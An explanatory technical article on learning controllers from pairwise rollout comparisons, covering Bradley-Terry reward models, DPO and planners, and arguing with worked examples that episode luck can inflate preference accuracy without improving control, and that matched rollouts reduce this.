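# Learning control from comparisons of rollouts: why accurate preference prediction may not produce a better controller

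## How does a controller learn from comparisons of its rollouts?

Preference-based reinforcement learning methods train a controller from judgements about which of two recorded runs went better. A person, or a program standing in for one, makes the judgements, and a learning algorithm uses many of them to adjust the controller. Nobody has to demonstrate the desired behaviour or write a formula for it. Researchers have applied these methods to simulated and physical robots, to video games and, under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), to language models.

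Take a robot arm that has to push a block across a table onto a marked target. Several times a second a camera delivers an image, and the arm's software answers with a motion command. The rule that maps what the system observes to its next action is the *policy*, or controller. An *episode* is one run from a starting condition to an end, including all its random events: where the block lay at first, how slippery the table was, whether somebody bumped it. Running the policy in one episode leaves a recorded sequence of observations and actions, the *rollout* or trajectory. A reward is a number attached to a single step, for instance the centimetres by which that step brought the block closer to the target, and the total over a rollout is its *return*. (Many authors weight later rewards slightly less, a practice known as discounting.)

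The arm works in *closed loop*. Each push moves the block, which changes the next image, which determines the next push. A small error early in an episode can therefore lead the arm into positions that its training data never contained.

### Why compare runs instead of scoring them

Ordinary reinforcement learning needs a reward function, and writing a good one is hard. In *Test-driven Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control*, Yu, Wu and Ke (2025) argue that this is because the reward has to both define the best behaviour and guide the learner towards it. In the pushing task, a reward of 1 when the block is on the target defines the task exactly but gives no guidance to an arm that has never touched the block. A reward for every contact guides the arm to the block, but also rewards it for tapping the block repeatedly without moving it to the target.

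Asking people for scores avoids the formula, but the same person may give a rollout 6 out of 10 on Monday and 7 on Tuesday. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) introduced the modern form of the comparison method and found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. Earlier researchers had also learned from rankings, mostly in small problems with hand-coded features, and the 2017 work extended the idea to deep neural networks. Contractors watched two clips of one to two seconds each and picked the better one, called them equal, or marked them as impossible to compare. They typically took three to five seconds to answer.

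On eight simulated robot tasks, policies trained with 700 comparisons performed nearly as well as policies trained by reinforcement learning on the true reward. Human verdicts were between half as efficient and just as efficient as verdicts computed from the true reward, though each human-label result comes from a single training run. Results were more mixed on seven Atari games. With 5,500 human comparisons, the policies learned substantially on most games but never got past the first level of Qbert. A simulated one-legged robot also learned to do backflips, a behaviour for which no reward function was available, from 900 comparisons collected in less than an hour.

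Comparisons also make failed runs, which robots produce in great numbers, usable as training data. For a successful demonstration, the progress label can simply rise from 0 to 1 over the length of the video. It is harder to label an attempt in which the block comes near the target, slides away and comes back halfway. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, call such labels ill-defined and costly, whereas the order between a failure and a success is obvious. Their robot reward model learns partly from comparisons built without extra human labelling. Each pair sets an expert run against a failed one, a run that fits the instruction against one that fits a different instruction, or a video playing forwards against the same video with a stretch rewound.

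### From verdicts to numbers

A verdict such as "A went better than B" contains no number, and a learning algorithm needs one. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952 as a way of ranking items from paired comparisons. It gives each rollout a hidden score R and ties the probability of a verdict to the difference between two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R_A − R_B)))

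Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a growing lead pushes it towards one. Chess ratings work the same way: the gap between two players' Elo points predicts how often the stronger one wins. In control, R is usually the sum of the rewards that a neural network assigns to the steps of a rollout. This network is the *reward model*, a learned function that scores behaviour. Fitting it means choosing its weights so that the verdicts people actually gave become probable, which amounts to minimising the cross-entropy loss

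L = −[ y log P + (1 − y) log(1 − P) ]

over all pairs, where y is 1 if the judge picked A, 0 if the judge picked B, and ½ for a tie.

Suppose a half-trained reward model assigns 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0 to the three steps of run A, in which the block reaches the target, and 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 to the steps of run B, in which it stops short. The totals are 2.0 and 1.2, so the difference is 0.8 and P is 1/(1 + exp(−0.8)), or about 0.69. If the judge picks A, the loss is −log 0.69, or about 0.37. If the judge picks B, the loss is about 1.17, and its gradient with respect to the difference is more than twice as large (0.69 against 0.31 in magnitude). Training on a choice of A increases the difference. When it reaches 1.5, P is 0.82 and the loss is 0.20.

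The loss depends only on the two totals. Moving half a point from the third step of run A to its first does not change it, and neither does adding 10 to both totals. Comparisons cannot reveal a uniform shift of all returns, but this is harmless because such a shift does not affect which policy is best (*When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, 2026).

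Christiano and colleagues adjusted the model for careless judges by assuming a 10 percent chance of a random answer, which keeps the predicted probability between 0.05 and 0.95 however large the difference in total reward. A more basic objection is that people may not judge clips by total reward. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) considers a reward that arrives only at the goal. Two clips that end before the block reaches the target then both have a total of zero, even if the block moves towards the target in one and away from it in the other. Any judge would prefer the clip in which it moves towards the target. The paper therefore assumes instead that people judge by *regret*, meaning how far the actions fall short of what the best policy would have done from the same states.

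Some preferences cannot be represented by scores. Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems*, give the example of a judge who compares a robot's position, speed and stability and prefers whichever option is better on two of the three. Suppose run A ranks first, second and third on these features, run B third, first and second, and run C second, third and first. Then A beats C, C beats B, and B beats A, so the runs cannot be given scores that match these preferences. Most methods in use still keep the Bradley-Terry formula with summed rewards, because it is simple and has worked well in practice.

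### Fitting a reward model and training on it

Christiano and colleagues ran three processes at the same time. In the first, the policy produced rollouts, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted it to collect more predicted reward. In the second, software selected pairs of clips from these rollouts and sent them to people to compare. In the third, supervised learning refitted the reward model to all the comparisons so far, and the refitted model supplied the rewards for further policy updates. People compared a few hundred or a few thousand clips, while the reward model scored every step the policy took. In the 2017 experiments, human feedback covered less than 1 percent of the policy's interactions with its environment.

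For the pushing arm, the cycle might start with flailing. Judges prefer clips in which the hand drifts towards the block, the reward model learns to assign higher numbers to such steps, and the policy begins to reach for the block. The clips then show pushes, some straighter than others, and the judges choose between those. The two clips in a pair generally begin from different states, because the researchers did not assume that they could reset the system at will. They acknowledged that this makes a verdict harder to interpret. A clip looks better if the block started closer to the target, whatever the arm does.

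Language-model training uses the same two ingredients, usually with a fixed set of comparisons and a leash on the policy. In the notation of Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, x is a prompt, y a response, r the reward model and π_ref a frozen copy of the model from before this stage of training. The policy π then maximises

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

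where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the new policy's probabilities have moved from those of the frozen copy, and β sets the price of moving. The penalty keeps the policy near the kind of output on which the reward model is accurate, since a policy free to roam may find behaviour that the model overrates.

### Updating the policy directly

Rafailov and colleagues then showed how to do without a separate reward model. Their method, direct preference optimization (DPO), starts from the known solution of the penalised problem just given. The best policy takes the frozen copy's probabilities and multiplies each by exp(r(x, y)/β), then divides by a constant Z(x) so that everything sums to one. Solving for the reward gives

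r(x, y) = β log[ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ] + β log Z(x)

Computing Z(x) would require a sum over every possible response, which is out of reach. The Bradley-Terry formula, however, uses only the difference between two rewards, and for two responses to the same prompt Z(x) cancels. With y_w for the preferred response, y_l for the other and σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), the loss for one pair becomes

L_DPO = −log σ( β log[ π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ] − β log[ π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ] )

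At the start, the policy equals its frozen copy, so both log ratios are zero, σ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose that after some training the preferred response is 7.4 times as probable as under the frozen copy (a log ratio of 2) and the other is 0.37 times as probable (a log ratio of −1). With β at 0.1, the bracket equals 0.1 × (2 − (−1)) = 0.3, σ is 0.57 and the loss falls to 0.55. Each update raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the other, most strongly for pairs that the policy's implied rewards rank in the wrong order.

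For a robot, the prompt corresponds to a starting state and the response to a sequence of actions. Hejna and colleagues applied the idea to control by summing the log-probabilities of the actions in each clip and training the policy to give the preferred clip the higher sum. On MetaWorld, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, their method matched earlier reinforcement learning methods and trained 1.6 times as fast.

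Researchers disagree about which problems these direct updates can handle. Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, argue that DPO and its close relatives suit only one-shot decisions or deterministic environments, and only comparisons between whole trajectories from the same starting state. The derivation supports the requirement of a shared starting state, because Z(x) cancels only if both trajectories have the same x. The log-probability of the arm's actions also has no term for random events such as a gust or a slippery patch, even though one may have decided the comparison. Hejna and colleagues claim that their version covers general control problems, but this depends on the regret account of human judgement, and Assmus and colleagues object that a judge may not know what the best policy would have done.

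Their own algorithm estimates the difference between two clips from the share of judges who prefer one of them. If three out of four judges prefer clip A, inverting the Bradley-Terry formula gives a difference of log 3, or about 1.1. The algorithm then weights this estimate by how much more or less likely the new policy is to take the recorded actions than the policy that took them. It doesn't need a reward model or a shared starting state, but it needs several judges to compare each pair.

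### Scoring the candidates of a planner

Comparisons can also help when the controller chooses actions. A planner for the pushing arm generates several possible action sequences, or *candidates*. A world model, a network trained to forecast the consequences of actions, predicts where each would lead. The planner scores these predictions, carries out the sequence with the best score, and then plans again from the new position.

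Huang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Traj-LeWM*, built such a planner and tested it on several tasks, including Push-T, a simulated block-pushing task close to the running example. In each planning round, the planner samples 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 with the lowest cost and shifts its sampling towards them. The system it builds on, LeWM, measured cost only by the distance between the predicted endpoint and the goal, so very different paths to the same endpoint had equal cost. *Traj-LeWM* adds a second cost that depends on the whole predicted path and is learned from pairs of trajectories. The preferred trajectory is always an expert run. The other may be the same run paired with the wrong goal, a copy with noise added to its middle, or a failed run by the planner itself from the same start towards the same goal. The loss is again the Bradley-Terry loss, with the sign reversed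 because lower cost is better.

In this arrangement the policy is the whole procedure of sampling, predicting and ranking, and no separate policy network is trained to minimise the learned cost. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, a survey of 114 methods, point out that selection needs only the correct order of the candidates, whereas a reward used to train a policy is exposed to a learner that optimises against it.

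### What pairwise accuracy measures

However the comparisons enter, developers want to know whether the model has learned them, and the usual check is *pairwise accuracy*. They set some pairs aside before training and afterwards count the share in which the model scores the preferred item higher:

pairwise accuracy = (held-out pairs ranked correctly) / (all held-out pairs)

*Event2Reward* (2026) reports that a model for robot rollouts picked the successful run over the failed one in 417 of 433 held-out pairs, or 96.3 percent, compared with 50 percent expected from guessing.

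Pairwise accuracy is an *offline score*, meaning that it is computed on recorded data without running the policy. It takes a few seconds to compute, needs no robot time and cannot damage anything, and every laboratory with the same pairs can repeat it. It also suits data that consist of comparisons. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) argues that if people supply only comparisons, it is unclear whether a true numerical reward exists beyond the order they reveal; an error measure based on pairs ignores the arbitrary scale of the scores and stays close to how developers train reward models. According to *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), reward models are evaluated primarily by accuracy.

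Preference accuracy ignores the size of differences between rollouts. Two reward models might each misrank one pair in ten, and so both score 90 percent, even if one misranks two runs that left the block a millimetre apart and the other ranks a run that knocked the block off the table above one that left it on the target. Accuracy also ignores the margin between the scores a model assigns. A lead of 0.01 counts as much as a lead of 10, although a policy trained on those scores would respond to them very differently.

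A preference model's measured accuracy depends as much on the choice of test pairs as on the model. Suppose a model ranks a success above a failure 99 percent of the time but ranks two successes correctly only 55 percent of the time. Its accuracy is 90 percent on a test set with 80 percent success-failure pairs and 20 percent success-success pairs, but 64 percent if those proportions are reversed. A robot arm that already succeeds in most episodes will produce mainly success-success pairs, which this model ranks poorly. Averaging over pairs also hides how errors are distributed when there are many options to choose from. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark for language reward models, therefore adds a stricter measure that counts a model as correct only if it ranks the preferred response above every alternative.

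Accuracy on held-out pairs also doesn't measure how well the reward model will score the policy's later behaviour. The pairs record past behaviour, which training is meant to change. Once the arm pushes harder or approaches from the other side, the reward model has to score rollouts unlike any in the test set.

A reward model's accuracy in predicting preferences doesn't show how well the policy controls the system. In *Learning a Reward Function using Preference Comparisons*, a tutorial for the Python library imitation, a program learns to control a simulated pendulum from comparisons that the computer generates from the true reward. After 200 comparisons, the reward model ranks 95.5 percent of its training pairs correctly, but the policy's average true return is about −1,210, compared with about −1,200 after the first round. The tutorial runs only 5 rounds and recommends 60 for better performance,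 so the flat return is not evidence against the method.

Even with a full training budget, the arm's success rate may not rise with the preference model's accuracy. A team can collect honest verdicts, fit a model that ranks nineteen out of twenty held-out pairs correctly, update the policy or the planner by any of these routes, and find that the arm puts the block on the target no more often than before. The model learned something about good pushing from the verdicts, since it can rank old runs, but this did not help the controller choose better pushes.

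## How can luck in the episode outweigh the quality of the actions?

Accurate preference prediction can fail to produce a better controller when luck determines most of the verdicts. Suppose the pushing arm earns more reward the closer the block lies to the target. A clumsy push that starts with the block four centimetres from the target on a dry table will usually earn a higher return than a careful push that starts thirty centimetres away on a wet one. A judge who prefers the clumsy rollout is right, because it did go better, but the verdict contains almost no information about how to push.

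### Splitting the return

The simplest description of a return adds three terms:

R = q + e + n

Here q is the quality of the policy, meaning its average return over all the episodes it might meet. The *episode effect* e is the part of the return that starting conditions and outside events determine, whatever the policy does. The remaining noise n covers everything else, such as the random element that many policies include in their choice of actions. Both e and n average zero. For a single policy q is constant, so if e and n are independent,

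Var(R) = Var(e) + Var(n)

and the fraction Var(e) / Var(R) measures how much of the variation between rollouts comes from the episodes.

The sum assumes that a wet table costs every policy the same number of points, which is rarely true. Sakib (2026), in *Luck Is Not Skill*, gives a version without that assumption. Let ω stand for all the randomness of the environment in one episode. For a fixed task and policy,

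Var(R) = Var_ω( E[R | ω] ) + E_ω( Var[R | ω] )

The term Var_ω(E[R | ω]), written σ²_env, measures how much the policy's average return changes from one set of conditions to another. The term E_ω(Var[R | ω]), written σ²_pol, measures how much the return varies when the conditions stay the same. Sakib calls the ratio

λ = σ²_env / (σ²_env + σ²_pol)

the *luck share*. He warns against reading σ²_pol as pure skill, because it also contains the interaction between policy and environment: the same fault may ruin one attempt and leave another unharmed, depending on what the policy does next.

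Estimating λ requires running the same policy several times under each of several conditions. Take three conditions and three runs of the arm in each, with invented returns:

| Condition | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block near, table dry | 11 | 12 | 13 | 12 |
| Block far, table dry | 5 | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| Block far, table wet | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

The variance within each row is 1, which estimates σ²_pol. The variance of the three row means is 21, which includes 1/3 from noise because each mean averages only three runs. Subtracting that 1/3 leaves 20.7 for σ²_env, so λ is 20.7/21.7, or 0.95. The estimate is very rough with so few rows. Sakib used eight conditions with eight runs each for every task. When the subtraction gives a negative number, he sets it to zero, which raises the estimate by about 0.03 if the true luck share is zero.

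Sakib measured the luck share of a small language model that handles customer requests in a simulated back office, where a quarter of the eligible tool calls run into a fault. The share was between 0.33 and 0.38 before training and between 0.44 and 0.53 after 100 training steps. Because Sakib chose the mixture of faults to make luck matter, these numbers do not show what is typical. The change during training does show that the luck share depends on the policy as well as the environment. A policy that learns to retry after a fault changes how much the fault affects the outcome, and when a policy acts more consistently, the environment accounts for a larger fraction of the variance.

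In *Learned Bow Control on a Measured Bowed-String Model* (2026), a policy is trained to control the bow on a simulated string and sustain the regular vibration of a normal note. The researchers trained the policy five times with different random seeds and ran each version from the same ten starting conditions. The averages for the ten starts had a spread of 19.4 percentage points, while the averages for the five trained versions had a spread of 1.3. A comparison between one run of one version and one run of another would therefore mostly reflect the difference in starts. However, versions with similar overall averages can differ widely on particular starts. With twenty seeds, results averaged over only three starts had a typical standard deviation between seeds of 10.3 points, so the additive formula is too simple here as well.

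### A better policy that wins 55 percent of the time

Suppose the episode effect has a standard deviation of 5 points and the remaining noise has a standard deviation of 1 point, both normally distributed. Policy B is better than policy A by 1 point on average. The luck share for either policy is 25/26, or 96 percent.

Run A in one episode and B in another, and compare the returns. The difference has a mean of 1 in B's favour. Its variance is 2 × (25 + 1) = 52, because each rollout brings its own luck and its own noise, and the standard deviation is therefore 7.2. The probability that B's rollout wins is

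P(B wins) = Φ(1 / 7.2) ≈ 0.555

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the two policies were equally good, each would win half the time. B's advantage changes the winner in only 5.5 pairs out of 100, namely those that B would otherwise have lost by less than a point.

A win rate of 55.5 percent is hard to tell from 50. With p for the win rate, a two-sided test at the 5 percent level has an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference after about

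N = [ (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5) ]² ≈ 640

comparisons, each with a fresh rollout from both policies. Using the returns themselves instead of the verdicts would reduce this to about 410, since a verdict discards the size of the difference. If the episode effect had a standard deviation of 1 instead of 5, B would win 69 percent of the time and about 50 comparisons would be enough.

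For comparison, Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots on 700 human verdicts. That figure isn't strictly comparable to the 640 verdicts in the test above, because a reward model combines information from many different pairs, while the test only determines whether B beats A. But 640 verdicts per one-point difference would be too many for a training run that has to find hundreds of such improvements.

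### A model that predicts luck

The same luck that hides B's advantage can make a preference model look excellent. Suppose the model has learned to read the episode effect from the recording, because the first image shows where the block lies and how wet the table is, and has learned nothing about actions. Give it two rollouts of the same policy and let it pick the one with the luckier episode. The difference in episode effects has a correlation of ρ = 5/√26, or 0.98, with the difference in returns. For two normal variables with mean zero, the probability of having the same sign is

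1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π ≈ 0.937

The model therefore predicts 93.7 percent of the verdicts correctly, and its scores would be the same whatever the arm did. Pairs that set A against B hardly expose the problem:

| What the model knows | Two runs of one policy | A against B |
|---|---|---|
| Episode effect only | 93.7% | 92.3% |
| Which policy acted | 50.0% | 55.5% |
| Both | 93.7% | 93.8% |

A developer who selects models by pairwise accuracy would prefer a model that uses only the episode effect to one that uses only which policy is better. Adding policy information to the episode-effect model raises accuracy on A-against-B pairs by about 1.5 points. Sampling error on 400 held-out pairs is about 1.3 points, so the developer could easily miss the one improvement that matters for control.

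Luck also makes the test pairs easy to predict. Park and Collins (2026), in *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, note that preference accuracy depends on the size of the true difference between the two options. They sort their held-out pairs into four bins by that difference and weight the bins equally, so easy pairs don't dominate the average. In the worked example, the model that predicts from luck alone is right more than 99.9 percent of the time when two runs of one policy differ by 5 points, and about 64 percent of the time when they differ by half a point. Sorting the pairs this way by difference in return would lower the model's score but would not separate luck from skill, because luck produces most of the large differences and many of the small ones.

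### Why the episode effect cannot tell the policy what to do

The best policy is the one with the highest expected return, E[q + e + n]. The distribution of e is the same for every policy, since the arm cannot affect where the block starts or whether somebody bumps the table. So e adds the same constant to every policy's expected return and doesn't change their ranking. Similarly, any part of a reward model's score that the model computes from the starting conditions alone cannot change which actions score highest from that start.

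Reinforcement learning algorithms that adjust a policy step by step follow the same logic. They raise the log-probability of an action in proportion to the return that followed. Let b(s) be any quantity that depends on the state s and not on the action a taken there. Its average contribution to the update is

Σ_a π(a|s) · b(s) · ∇log π(a|s) = b(s) · ∇ Σ_a π(a|s) = b(s) · ∇1 = 0

because the probabilities of all actions sum to one however the policy changes. The textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) uses this result to justify subtracting a *baseline*, an estimate of the return to be expected from the current state, before each update. The subtraction leaves the expected update unchanged and, with a good baseline, makes individual updates less noisy.

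The zero is an average over many episodes. In any single batch of rollouts, an algorithm without a good baseline strengthens whatever the arm did in lucky episodes and weakens whatever it did in unlucky ones. These errors cancel only over many episodes, and the larger the episode effect, the more episodes it takes.

The argument covers only terms that the actions cannot influence. If fast pushes work on a dry table and slow pushes on a wet one, the wetness should affect how the arm pushes, even though the arm cannot change it. The value of a state reached halfway through the episode also matters, because earlier actions helped produce that state. A reward model should therefore still take the starting conditions as input, but it fails when it uses them in place of the actions.

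### Do trained models take the shortcut?

Researchers who predict whether a language model will succeed at a problem have looked for this failure directly, since they can run the same model on the same problem many times. The difficulty of the problem then plays the part of the episode effect. Their usual score is the AUROC, which equals pairwise accuracy over all pairs of one success and one failure, with half credit for ties. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, splits it into two parts:

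AUROC_pooled = w · AUROC_within + (1 − w) · AUROC_between

where w is the share of pairs whose two attempts concern the same problem. A predictor that looks only at the problem gives all attempts at it the same score, so its within-problem AUROC is exactly one half. When the data contain only one attempt per problem, w is zero, and even a very high pooled score cannot show that the predictor distinguishes good attempts from bad ones. Recordings from a physical robot are usually like this, because no two episodes begin in quite the same way.

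Bulut reconstructed a published type of probe, a small classifier that uses a language model's internal activations over the first few tokens to predict whether the answer will be correct. After four tokens, the AUROC pooled across problems was 0.849, in line with the published result. Among attempts at the same problem, it was 0.496, no better than guessing. On 192,000 answers by DeepSeek-R1, an estimate of difficulty that did not use the attempt itself reached an AUROC of 0.873.

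Other signals still help distinguish correct from incorrect answers to the same question, but much less than the pooled score suggests. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) examines measures of how certain a model is about the tokens it writes. One measure ranked correct answers above incorrect ones in 80.1 percent of pairs from different questions and 58.3 percent of pairs from the same question. The pooled figure was 79.9 percent because about 99 percent of the pairs came from different questions.

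A theoretical account of why training favours the shortcut comes from Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *V0*. Their predictor estimates whether a particular language model, at a particular stage of its training, will solve a problem X. It also receives a context C, which records how that model did on other problems. The context reveals how strong the model is overall, and the predictor is supposed to work out from X which problems are hard for it. With Y for the outcome and I for mutual information, the reduction in uncertainty about one quantity from knowing another, the available information splits into

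I(Y; X, C) = I(Y; C) + I(Y; X | C)

Zhang and colleagues prove that whenever success rates differ between contexts, a predictor can lower its training loss by fitting those rates alone and ignoring X. The term I(Y; C) measures how much this shortcut can lower the loss. Suppose half the contexts have a success rate of 90 percent and the other half 10 percent. The loss is 1 bit per prediction without any information, and 0.47 bits for a predictor that knows only the context. Zhang and colleagues also claim that gradient descent will learn the shortcut first because it is the simpler pattern. This is plausible, but their theorem doesn't prove it.

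Their analysis of test scores matches the worked example. A predictor that uses only the context correctly ranks most pairs that compare a weaker and a stronger model on the same problem, since the stronger model usually does better. But it gives the same score to every problem for a given model, so its AUROC is 0.5 when the task is to predict which of two problems that model will solve. With only 32 records in its context, the trained system came close to this pattern, ranking 76.5 percent of the pairs of models correctly but reaching an AUROC of 0.538 within a single model. With 512 records, the figures were 85.6 percent and 0.733.

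For the pushing arm, the starting conditions correspond to the context and the actions correspond to the problem. The mathematics is the same, but how strongly a network relies on the shortcut has to be measured. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison of training losses, a predictor trained without any protection against the shortcut still had an AUC of 0.686 within a single model. Adding a loss that ranks problems within the same context, which cancels any term that depends only on the context, raised the AUC to 0.705.

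Differences in ability between the agents being tested can also inflate a predictor's score. In *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026), predictions of which agent succeeds on which task reached an AUC of 0.715 even with the same difficulty estimate for every task, because they still used differences in agent ability. With the best possible difficulty estimates, the AUC was 0.937.

### Luck is different from labelling error

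Work on unreliable preferences has mostly studied judges who make mistakes. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for preference-based reinforcement learning, simulates careless judges by reversing the correct verdict with a fixed probability. In the worked example, the judge makes no mistakes, yet 44.5 percent of the verdicts favour the worse policy.

Careless judging and luck also need different remedies. Asking nine more judges about the same pair will usually correct one judge's careless verdict, but it won't correct for a lucky rollout, because ten careful judges will all prefer it. Only new episodes can reveal that its policy is worse. Careless judging also lowers pairwise accuracy, since nobody can predict a random reversal. If a judge reverses one verdict in ten, even a perfect model is limited to 90 percent on the recorded verdicts. Luck that is visible in the recording raises accuracy because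 it makes the verdicts easier to predict.

Collecting new episodes solves the problem only if luck is reasonably symmetric. For example, a careful push might always return 0, while a risky one returns +1 in 60 percent of episodes and −10 in the other 40 percent, when the block falls off the table. The risky push wins 60 percent of the comparisons but has an average return of −3.4. A model that learns how often each push wins will rank the risky one first, and more comparisons will only reinforce that ranking.

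*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) tested gambles in a simulated delivery task, in which entering certain cells ended the episode with an even chance of a high or a low reward. The researchers generated 3,000 comparisons for each of ten versions of the task. When simulated judges compared the rewards actually received, learning produced a near-optimal policy in all ten versions under three of the four reward settings, but in none under the fourth. When the judges compared regret, which measures the quality of the decision, learning succeeded in all ten versions under all four settings. Removing the random errors from the judgements based on rewards received did not prevent the failures. These simulations do not show whether human judges can ignore a lucky outcome and assess the decision behind it.

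Even among genuine labelling errors, the error rate does not determine the damage. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, reversed between 10 and 40 percent of the verdicts in three simulated walking and running tasks. In one condition they chose the reversed pairs at random. In another they concentrated the reversals on pairs of similar trajectories, where a person would be most likely to slip. All policies learned with RIME, a method that tries to detect and correct wrong verdicts. The final returns, averaged over five runs, were:

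| Task and type of error | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, random pairs | 848 | 633 | 363 | 120 |
| Walker, similar pairs | 777 | 658 | 517 | 360 |
| HalfCheetah, random pairs | 652 | 555 | 473 | 309 |
| HalfCheetah, similar pairs | 585 | 568 | 381 | 270 |
| Quadruped, random pairs | 575 | 328 | 313 | 102 |
| Quadruped, similar pairs | 443 | 278 | 214 | 89 |

In Walker, mistakes about similar trajectories did less harm at the two highest error rates, as one would expect, since similar trajectories usually have similar returns. In Quadruped, they did more harm at every error rate, although returns varied so much between runs that most of these differences are uncertain. In HalfCheetah, errors on similar pairs did even more harm when the reward model's prediction was also uncertain, and at a 40 percent error rate the policy learned nothing.

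Errors on similar pairs did less harm than random errors by the widest margin in CartPole, where a cart has to keep a pole upright. A small vision-language model judged the pairs and got 45.8 percent wrong, mostly pairs of similar images. The policy trained on its verdicts reached a return of −201, against −2,237 for a policy trained with random errors at the same rate. Two larger judges made far fewer mistakes, and their errors did more harm than random ones, but Li and colleagues ran each larger model only once.

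Verdicts decided by luck favour whichever episode began better. How an episode began is a visible feature, so a reward model can learn this pattern, whereas random errors would tend to average out. A filter such as RIME may make the problem worse, because it keeps verdicts that agree with the reward model's predictions and treats strong disagreement as a sign of error. If the reward model has learned to favour easy starts, the verdicts that strongly disagree with it are those in which good actions overcame a bad start, and the filter would tend to discard or reverse them.

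### The nearest experiments

No known experiment has yet combined a preference model that predicts held-out verdicts well, a controller trained on it that fails to improve, and a test that identifies luck between episodes as the cause. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It studies programs that monitor a language-model agent and predict whether the current run will fail, so that an operator can stop the run early and save the cost of finishing it.

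In one example, an agent attempted two programming tasks ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor that knows only these rates assigns every run of the easy task a failure risk of 0.1 and every run of the hard task 0.9. Of the 100 pairs of a failed and a successful run, it ranks 81 correctly, gets one wrong and ties on 18, for an AUROC of 0.90. The ties are the pairs in which both runs come from the same task, where the predictor can only guess which run failed.

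In the full data sets, more than 99.93 percent of the pairs compared different tasks or different agents. A predictor that knew only the difficulty of the task reached a pooled AUROC of up to 0.945, but exactly 0.500 within a task. Predictors that read the early part of a run reached only 0.50 to 0.55 within a task. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues then replayed the recorded runs under a fixed token budget to see whether acting on the predictions would help. Early stopping became worthwhile only at a within-task AUROC of roughly 0.84 to 0.93, far above what the early predictors achieved. Using difficulty to decide which tasks got more of the budget worked better.

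This shows a gap between the accuracy of predictions and the quality of decisions based on them, and attributes it to differences between tasks. But the decision was whether to stop a run, the evidence comes from replayed recordings, and nobody trained a policy on the predictions.

*Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) runs a controller in closed loop on rewards learned from preferences and finds that it exploits errors in those rewards. At every step, the planner draws 256 action sequences, simulates them with the true physics, and scores them with the learned reward. All 256 start from the robot's current state, so any effect on the episode that the starting conditions have already fixed is the same for each sequence and cannot make the planner prefer a bad one to a good one. Luck could have had an effect only earlier, when the researchers trained the reward model on pairs of recorded segments.

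## Does comparing rollouts under the same conditions repair the signal?

Comparing two rollouts from the same episode removes the luck they share. In a simulator, a researcher can give policies A and B the same block position, wet table and bump at the same moment. Any remaining difference in return comes from what the two policies did, including their own random choices. Simulation engineers call this technique *common random numbers* because the simulator can use the same stream of pseudo-random numbers to generate random events in both runs.

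### What matching does to the variance

Let X and Y be the returns of the two rollouts, with means μ_X and μ_Y. Expanding the square gives the variance of their difference:

Var(X − Y) = E[ ((X − μ_X) − (Y − μ_Y))² ]

= E[(X − μ_X)²] + E[(Y − μ_Y)²] − 2 E[(X − μ_X)(Y − μ_Y)]

= Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2 Cov(X, Y)

The covariance between the two policies' returns is zero for rollouts from separate episodes. For matched rollouts, it is positive if the conditions that help one policy also help the other. Matching does not change the distribution of either policy's return, so the expected difference between them stays the same.

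In the worked example, each return has a variance of 26, of which 25 comes from the episode. Two matched rollouts share the episode effect, so their covariance is 25 and the variance of the difference falls from 52 to 26 + 26 − 50 = 2. Policy B, which is better by 1 point on average, now wins with probability Φ(1/√2), or 76 percent instead of 55.5. The test now needs about 27 comparisons instead of about 640. If it uses numerical returns rather than verdicts, it needs about 16 instead of 410.

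Matching also exposes a preference model that has learned only to recognise easy episodes. When A faces B, the accuracies become:

| What the model knows | Separate episodes | Same episode |
|---|---|---|
| Episode effect only | 92.3% | 50.0% |
| Which policy acted | 55.5% | 76.0% |
| Both | 93.8% | 76.0% |

The best possible accuracy is lower on matched pairs because random noise determines the outcome of almost a quarter of them. A developer who looked only at accuracy would think matching had made the model worse.

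These figures assume that a wet table costs both policies the same number of points. If the policies respond differently to the same conditions, their episode effects are only partly correlated, and much of the gain disappears:

| Correlation of episode effects | Variance of difference | B wins | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (separate episodes) | 52 | 55.5% | 640 |
| 0.5 | 27 | 57.6% | 330 |
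| 0.9 | 7 | 64.7% | 90 |
| 1 | 2 | 76.0% | 27 |

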